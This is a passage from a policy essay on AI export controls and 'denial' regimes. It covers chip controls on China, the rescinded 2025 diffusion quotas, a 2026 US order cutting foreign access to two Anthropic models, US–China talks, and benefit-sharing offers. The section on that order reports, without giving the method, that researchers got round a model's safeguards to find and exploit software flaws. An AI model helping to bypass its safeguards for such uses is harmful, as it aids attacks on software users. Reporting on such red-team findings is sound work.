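where t is the delay in years, g the yearly gain in efficiency, and 1/k the follower's share of the leader's compute. With a delay of seven months and a gain of 3x a year, k is about 1.9, so the follower would have roughly half the leader's compute. At 16x a year, k is about 5, and it would have only a fifth. The same gap is therefore compatible with a mild shortage or a severe one.

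The controls probably sped up the development of substitutes. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the home market by the time the H200s arrived. China had been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, because companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy local chips and help make them work. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American companies out would benefit their Chinese rivals. He wanted to sell more chips, but the later market figures are consistent with his argument.

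Denial may therefore have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but shortened the period for which denial would work. Whether this was a good trade depends mostly on how the United States used the time, and for most of these years it did not use it to slow down or to negotiate a common limit. The delay would be more valuable if the decisive period for AI is the next two or three years than if the rivalry lasts for decades.

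### Quotas for most of the world

The controls on China did not settle how to treat other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework extended chip licensing to the whole world and, for the first time, put controls on the weights of some advanced models.

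U.S. officials justified the diffusion framework partly on safety grounds. According to the text reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also had commercial and strategic reasons. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

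Supporters of limiting friendly countries too argued that data centres would otherwise move there. Harithas (2025) wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that companies naturally go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that these places may not be reliably aligned with the United States and may be hard to insulate from Beijing.

The framework sorted countries into three groups.

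| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favoured** | The United States and 18 allies | Presumption of approval, and no licence needed for many sales | Available to companies based there, under security rules |
| **Middle** | About 120 countries | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| **Barred** | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

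The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) put the number of capped countries at about 120. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were capped, as were India, Israel and Singapore. The 18 included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose help the United States needed to restrict supplies to China.

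Each country in the middle group could receive the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. The quota was formally a total processing performance of 790 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The quota was the same for every country, so it allowed roughly one H100 for every 27 Estonians and one for every 29,000 Indians.

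The quota was less severe than full denial, at least at first. By the calculation used for the MIRI draft, 50,000 H100s running at half speed for 100 days could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^26 operations, 400 times that draft's ceiling. A government that put its whole quota into one project could probably have trained a strong model by 2025 standards. It would have fallen further behind each year as the leaders bought more chips and its quota stayed the same.

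A country's quota could double if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances. Its companies could also apply to become approved data-centre operators, with their own allowances, once the two governments had reached an arrangement. Approved operators had to report their chips twice a year, protect model weights to a demanding standard, avoid ties to foreign militaries, and stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. This closely resembles the pattern in Verdier's model of the NPT, with one standard offer for most states, separate deals for some, and punishment for a few, except that none of the states had accepted the standard offer.

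American companies had better terms than local ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company from a favoured country could get approval to build in many countries at once, and that its chips did not count against the host's quota. It could place up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, with up to 7 per cent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than the quota for India's own buyers. India would have hosted plenty of computing power, but the American company would have owned much of it.

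The control on model weights could cover a model trained abroad if the developer had used American-controlled chips. A French company might have needed permission from Washington to send its own model's weights to a Brazilian bank. But the rule exempted open-weight models, so the company could have published the same weights for anyone to download without permission. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Because open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, this second exemption would have kept expanding.

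It also allowed approved operators to let customers in other countries use models over the internet. Under its terms, the government would restrict this access only if it placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

### Objections, and a rule that never took effect

The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about the limits on some EU member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Its objection was partly about the single market, since a company in Warsaw would face a quota that a company in Berlin would not. The quotas were also insulting to governments that had joined an American alliance, because they implied that Washington did not fully trust them with American technology.

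Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. The bureau said the delay was to give people time to study the rule and comment, but it also gave them time to order chips early. Chips exported before 2025 did not count against the quotas, which rewarded countries that had already stocked up. Buyers were already ordering as many AI chips as they could get, so a rise in sales that spring would be weak evidence of stockpiling.

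Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). No one ever had to comply with the quotas or the control on weights, so their history shows how governments react to being ranked but very little about whether the limits would have worked.

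The United States has since made policy in smaller pieces. Reuters reported in May 2025 on a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the framework would have allowed its ordinary buyers over three years. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked for comments on a programme to export American AI to partners (Federal Register, 2025). The H200 rule followed in January 2026 and the limits on remote access that November. The abandoned framework would have required cloud companies to question foreign customers who wanted to train the most advanced models, and barred approved operators from training them for companies outside the favoured group. The United States dropped these restrictions on rented chips before they took effect, then introduced the remote access limits eighteen months later.

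This record would make it hard for an excluded government to plan. The framework included a three-year schedule of quotas to give the industry predictability, but the schedule lasted only four months. Some changes gave countries more chips, as happened with the Emirates, but a country that gained access because of one president's preferences could lose it under the next.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

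Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both.

The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order did not affect the company's other models.

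Anthropic shut the two models off for Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Checking the people who log in would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into software that sends it requests automatically. The National Law Review (2026) warned that these companies might also have to keep their foreign employees and contractors from reaching the model indirectly.

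According to Anthropic, the order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round some of Fable 5's safeguards. It later said that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had used the method to find several software flaws and to show how one of them could be exploited. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls, he referred more generally to his department's evaluation of "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that goods reach someone who is not supposed to have them.

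Anthropic accepted that the method worked but disputed that it was dangerous. It said the flaws were minor, weaker models could find them too, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration. If this is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making these claims. It also reported that government testers at CAISI considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

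Nationality was an odd test for this danger. An American who can bypass a model's safeguards is no less dangerous than a foreigner who can, and most foreign users wanted help with ordinary work. The government may have chosen an export control mainly because it already had the legal power to impose one quickly. Anthropic said it supported giving officials the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

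The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He said in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

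Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quicker warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Foreign governments had no part in the published settlement, although most of the people affected by the order were probably their citizens.

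### The reaction abroad

Canada had particular reason to be upset, because Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reported that Canadian commentators took the order as proof that relying on American technology was risky and that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he stood to gain if people agreed.

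Two people in the security industry reacted similarly in interviews for ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Andrew Bloster of the software company Black Duck said that security leaders around the world were now wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market, and he pointed to growing interest in "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself. Keven Knight, who runs the security firm Talion, thought it would be too risky for the United States to keep the ban for long because China was catching up.

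Statements like these show alarm, but they are easy to make. Spending would be stronger evidence, and much of the spending on sovereign AI predates the order. Canada committed C$2 billion to domestic computing power in 2024, and the European Union announced a €20 billion plan for very large AI data centres in February 2025. The order may have increased political support for such plans, but it cannot have caused them. It also cannot have caused the development of the Chinese product Knight mentioned, a system similar to Mythos that 360 Security Technology launched in late June. A company could not have developed it in the two weeks since the order.

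Moves to Chinese or open-weight models are just as hard to attribute to the order. A foreign company that adopted Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the same month, might have been reacting to the order or might have wanted a cheap, capable model. A sudden shift among Fable 5's foreign users but not its American ones would be better evidence, though still hard to interpret because the American users had lost the model too.

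A lasting ban would have been quite different. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost access, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's earlier models were still available. For the first two weeks American customers had no access either, so the order gave them no advantage over foreign ones. Access became unequal on 26 June, when some American organisations got Mythos 5 back. No government could have built a data centre or trained a rival model in nineteen days, and few would have started either before knowing whether the ban would last.

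The order revealed the risk of relying on access. Suppose a hospital service values a year's use of a model at 1 and each later year a tenth less than the one before. Guaranteed permanent access would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the service thought there was a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access for good, the value would fall to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Losing nineteen days of use would take away only about 0.05. Almost all the damage would come from the service's new expectation that it might lose access for good, and restoring the model would not fully repair that damage. Some proposals would offer excluded states online access in return for restraint, and after June 2026 those states would have good reason to value it less.

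The ban's short duration may also be a poor guide to what the United States could do next time. Americans lost access to the models too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. If AI companies learned to check the nationality of every user, including those who reach a model through another company's software, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. Such a ban would disrupt Americans' work much less and could last much longer.

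## What governments have said and offered

The chip controls, the country quotas and the June 2026 order were all American decisions. A regime covering most of the world would also need China. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but neither government has publicly proposed a joint rule to bar other states from advanced AI.

### Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, Bessent announced talks with China to produce a protocol of best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said that lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models, Bessent Says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Daily Signal. The two countries could cooperate against non-state actors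 without agreeing on which other governments may have the technology.

The talks then became part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held their first AI dialogue in September under the same mechanism they use to discuss tariffs. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Countries outside the talks, such as Brazil and India, have some reason to dislike this arrangement, because negotiators who handle tariffs and AI together can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

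President Xi made a state visit to the United States later that month. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the presidents had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement called it "artificial intelligence".

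On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave rather different impressions of how far the talks had got. In his New York speech on the dialogue's aims, Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters that technical-level conversations had taken place but "we don't have anything to announce", as quoted in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

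After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's version was vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

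It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. A few days before the scheduled round, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would place a duty on the states that already have advanced AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

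The United States and China each restrict AI unilaterally or have said they may. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. These controls could stop some Chinese open-weight releases if officials applied them broadly.

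A limit on everyone looks unlikely for now. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Denying AI capabilities only to states that lack them would be easier to reconcile with Trump's position, because it need not slow American companies, though he might still object to an international body that inspected them.

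China's official position is harder to reconcile with denying AI capabilities to other states. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government said that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. It wants the United Nations to have the central role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. A year later President Xi Jinping warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities, The Daily Jagran reports. He has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil and India. In December a foreign ministry spokesperson again said that Beijing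 promotes open-source innovation and access to technology, according to *China vows deeper global economic integration, common development* (News, 2026).

China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to talk this way. Its companies gain users abroad by giving models away, and it is the main target of American controls. Its view could also change if a regime let it keep AI capabilities that other states were denied. China denounced the NPT as discriminatory for many years, then joined in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

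### What states without advanced AI have asked for

Nobody has asked states that lack AI capabilities to accept an AI version of the NPT, so they have not formally answered. Their statements on access to technology show what their opening position would probably be.

The broadest group is the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of developing countries that now has 134 members. In the Havana Declaration of September 2023, its leaders and China rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries, and said that states that dominate information technology should not use their position to contain other countries' economic and technological development. They were thinking largely of American sanctions, but a group of states that kept advanced AI to itself would closely match what they objected to.

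In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution was easy to support because it commits no one to pay for anything, so the number of sponsors is weak evidence of what rich countries would actually give. The broad support does suggest that openly opposing wider access would hurt a state diplomatically.

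In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. It scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. The agenda in the founding resolution includes capacity gaps, human oversight, and open-source software and models, but the resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI. The dialogue, in which excluded states have an equal voice, therefore can't discuss military AI, which would be one of the main reasons for excluding them.

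Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governing AI also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and gave one of its seven working groups the task of "democratizing AI resources". The summit's declaration included a voluntary charter on spreading access to those resources. India refused to join the NPT, so it is unlikely to sign a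 similar treaty on AI, especially now that it has a technology industry that would lose business.

Brazil made much the same case as chair of BRICS. At the group's summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders called for global AI rules centred on the United Nations and for attention to developing countries' needs. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries. Brazil already refuses some new nuclear inspections because of the dispute over disarmament, so it might well refuse AI inspections until the leading AI states accepted limits of their own.

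African governments have been more specific about what they lack. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that treats AI mainly as a tool for development. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, governments backed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, research and companies. They were asking for the means to build AI suited to African languages and needs, and access to a foreign company's AI would provide very little of that.

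These governments don't reject limits in principle. Leaders from Kenya and Singapore, for example, joined the September 2026 call for common standards. A government can want inspections but refuse to be inspected by states that exempt themselves. It is unclear from these texts how much any of these governments would give up in return for a good offer, and diplomats seldom reveal that before negotiations begin.

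### Is an unequal rule unfair?

A regime that decided today which countries may have these AI capabilities would reward those that developed them early. The United States and China have worked hard for their position, but they also benefited from large markets, existing wealth and immigrant engineers. Developers trained their models partly on text and pictures that people in other countries produced. A company that paid to develop a model can reasonably refuse to share it, but denial would also forbid other people to build one with their own money.

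The rank would also be permanent unless the treaty included a way for countries to qualify. Without one, a country that became rich, stable and careful over the next twenty years would have the same status as one that became a dictatorship.

Exclusion would also leave a country exposed to the risks that the holders take. If an American or Chinese system caused a worldwide disaster, Kenya would suffer from it despite having had no vote on whether to build the system. Kenya would also have given up some of the gains, perhaps in drug research, diagnosis or farming. A good medical model may be worth more to a country with few doctors than to one with many.

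Defenders of denial can point out that the spread of AI harms weak states too. A state with poor computer security would struggle to withstand attacks by its neighbours' AI, and an engineered disease would spread fastest where hospitals were already overwhelmed. A weak state might therefore gain more from denial than a rich one, provided it still got most of the technology's benefits.

How much access it would need depends on how much safer the regime made it. Let B be the yearly gain it would get from unrestricted AI, and σ the share of this gain it keeps under the regime. Let H be the harm from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which the regime lowers the yearly chance of one. The state is better off if

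d·H ≥ (1 − σ)·B

or, rearranged,

σ ≥ 1 − d·H / B

Suppose the gains, B, are 25 and the harm from a catastrophe, H, is 1,000. If denial lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point a year, the added safety is worth 10, and the state must keep at least 60 per cent of the gains to be no worse off. If most of the danger comes from the holders themselves, denial might lower the chance by only a fifth of a point, so the added safety would be worth 2 and the state would have to keep 92 per cent. These numbers are invented, but people do disagree about d, the amount by which denial lowers the risk. Those who think the danger lies in having many developers will find denial much easier to justify than those who think it lies in what the leading developers do.

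A state could be better off under denial and still have a fair complaint, because an alternative might treat it better. Suppose a limit that also bound the leaders would lower the yearly chance by three points. The safety would be worth 30, so the state would gain even if it lost every benefit of advanced AI. It could reasonably ask why it should accept the unequal rule. The leaders' only good answer would be that they would never agree to the equal one, and that refusal would be their own choice. Still, if that is true, a small state has to compare denial with what would otherwise happen.

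John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) argues that inequalities can be just if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to everyone under fair conditions. Rawls was writing about a single society and later declined to apply this test between countries, so it can't settle the question here, but it helps clarify the problem. Generous access might satisfy the condition about the least advantaged, but a fixed list of holders could never satisfy the condition about open positions, however much the holders paid. To meet that second condition, the regime would need a way for new states to qualify, or an expiry date.

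### Offers that might buy consent

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues (2025), describes three ways to share the benefits of AI. Leading states or companies could share the resources for making AI (such as computing power and data), widen access to finished systems, or hand over part of the income from AI.

The same work distinguishes several motives for such schemes, including economic development, technological self-determination in poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as winning partners for AI governance. A development programme would send the most help to the poorest countries, while one offered in exchange for restraint would favour the countries most able to build advanced AI, such as South Korea or Brazil, and might give Malawi almost nothing. Help that serves self-determination also tends to give countries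 the capacity that denial is meant to keep from them.

The leading states could let excluded states use their best models over the internet while the weights stay on the supplier's servers. A hospital in Lima would get the same answers as one in Boston. Access spreads some capability through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, but suppliers can watch for this and limit it. The larger weakness is that the supplier can end access in an afternoon, as the June 2026 order showed.

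A second supplier would help a lot if its decisions were independent of the first's. In the hospital example from that episode, permanent access was worth 10, and a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing it for good lowered the value to 5.3. If each of two suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of cutting the hospital off in any year, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 per cent. If the hospital can also replace one lost supplier before the next year, access is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2. But a joint American and Chinese regime would remove most of this protection, because the two governments would decide together whom to punish. Excluded states would have the most reliable access when the two governments were least united, which is also when denial is hardest to enforce.

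**Supervised compute.** An excluded state could instead have a data centre on its own soil, with inspectors or monitoring devices checking how the chips were used. It could then train models in its own languages and keep medical records within its borders. The supplier would find this harder to withdraw than online access, unless the chips needed its regular approval to keep working.

Supervision would have to be close. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 10^19 operations a second, so they would reach the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft in about 28 hours. An inspector who came every three months could miss dozens of forbidden runs. Even honest use would train engineers who could later work on a secret project, much as civilian nuclear help trained some of the people who built bombs. Supervised compute comes closest to what African governments have requested, but it is also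 the offer most likely to spread the capability among those the leaders could make while still calling the policy denial.

A share of the revenue gives a state no direct ability to build AI, though its government could spend the money on chips. The giver can always stop future payments but can't easily recover past ones, so large payments in advance are more convincing than promises to pay later.

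The law of the sea provides a precedent for a fixed formula. Under Article 82 of the 1982 UN convention, a state that extracts oil or minerals from the outer part of its continental shelf must make payments for other members to share. The payments start at 1 per cent of the value of production in the sixth year, rise by one percentage point a year, and stay at 7 per cent from the twelfth year. The convention's rules for mining the deep seabed would also have obliged mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries. The United States and other industrial states objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that obligation. Rich countries were evidently more willing to accept a payment formula than a requirement to transfer technology.

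The sums may also look small when shared widely. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and gave 1 per cent of it, or $10 billion, to countries with 4 billion people in total, each person would get $2.50. The same $10 billion divided among the 20 states most able to build advanced AI would give each $500 million a year. That might sway some of them, but it would do nothing for the poorer countries whose need is the usual moral argument for sharing.

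The leaders could give excluded states voting seats on the body that runs the regime. This would spread no capability, provided the body kept technical secrets from its members. A vote is also harder to take away than a subscription, since the leaders would usually have to amend the treaty to remove it. The excluded states could use their votes to defend the other benefits, for example by requiring a majority before a supplier could cut off a member.

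How much influence a vote gives a state depends on the body's rules. The IAEA's board has 35 members, of whom the General Conference elects 22, so states without nuclear weapons have real influence over inspections. At the International Monetary Fund, the largest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it has more than 15 per cent. Great powers can also ignore a body when they are outvoted. A vote is probably most useful to an excluded state when the body itself controls something, such as money already in its account or a data centre that it runs.

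A leading state could promise to defend a country that gave up advanced AI, without spreading the technology, as long as it kept its systems in its own hands. Any guarantee can fail, as the much weaker assurances given to Ukraine did. Help against hacking would be more practical. States with advanced AI could use their best models to find flaws in an excluded state's power grid or banks and repair them before attackers with weaker models could exploit them. The repairs would remain after the help stopped. However, foreign experts would have to inspect the country's most sensitive networks, and many governments would refuse.

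### The American AI export programme

The US government already has a scheme for sending AI abroad, but doesn't ask for restraint in return. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They must name the target countries or regions and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can then support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims include extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries.

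For a country that only wants good AI at a reasonable price, the programme could be a better offer than any in the published denial proposals. The country could get chips as well as access to AI, without signing a treaty or promising to stay behind. The programme would also spread capability, though how far depends on the package. Owning a data centre would be a real step towards a country building its own models, but it would have little control over one that an American company owned and ran.

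The exports must still comply with American export controls, so the host country bears the risk that Washington will change those controls. It could lose access to online models at once. Its chips would keep running for some years if they needed no outside approval, but it might be unable to replace them or get software updates. The arrangement therefore makes the host country dependent enough for later penalties to be effective, without any agreement about when the United States may impose them.

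The programme could become part of a denial regime if Washington began to require buyers to promise not to build advanced AI. It would then have to compete with China's open-weight models, which require no such promise and can't be withdrawn once downloaded. As long as those models are available, a country has little reason to give up its right to build advanced AI in exchange for a package it could partly replace for free.

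| Offer | Could the giver withdraw it? | Would it spread the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| **Access without weights** | Yes, at once | A little, through copying of outputs |
| **Supervised compute** | Partly, or at once if chips need approval | Yes, unless supervision is close |
| **Shared revenue** | Future payments only | Only if the state spends it on AI |
| **A vote** | With difficulty, though leaders may ignore it | No, if the body protects secrets |
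| **Security guarantee** | Yes, by failing to act | No, if the protector keeps its systems |
| **American export package** | Online models at once, chips more slowly | Yes, to a degree that depends on ownership |
| **Open weights, as Chinese companies provide** | No | Yes |

Excluded states could best trust the offers that are hardest to withdraw, but most of those offers spread the capability and so would tend to defeat the purpose of denying it.

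Some benefits could be shared in forms that no one could later switch off. Leading states could permanently give every health ministry a model that only reads chest X-rays, including its weights, without bringing anyone much closer to a cyberweapon. They could also hand over new medicines, improved seeds or repaired software that their most advanced systems had helped to produce. These transfers would cover health and farming fairly well, but a country that wanted advanced AI for its own software industry would still be giving up most of what it wanted.
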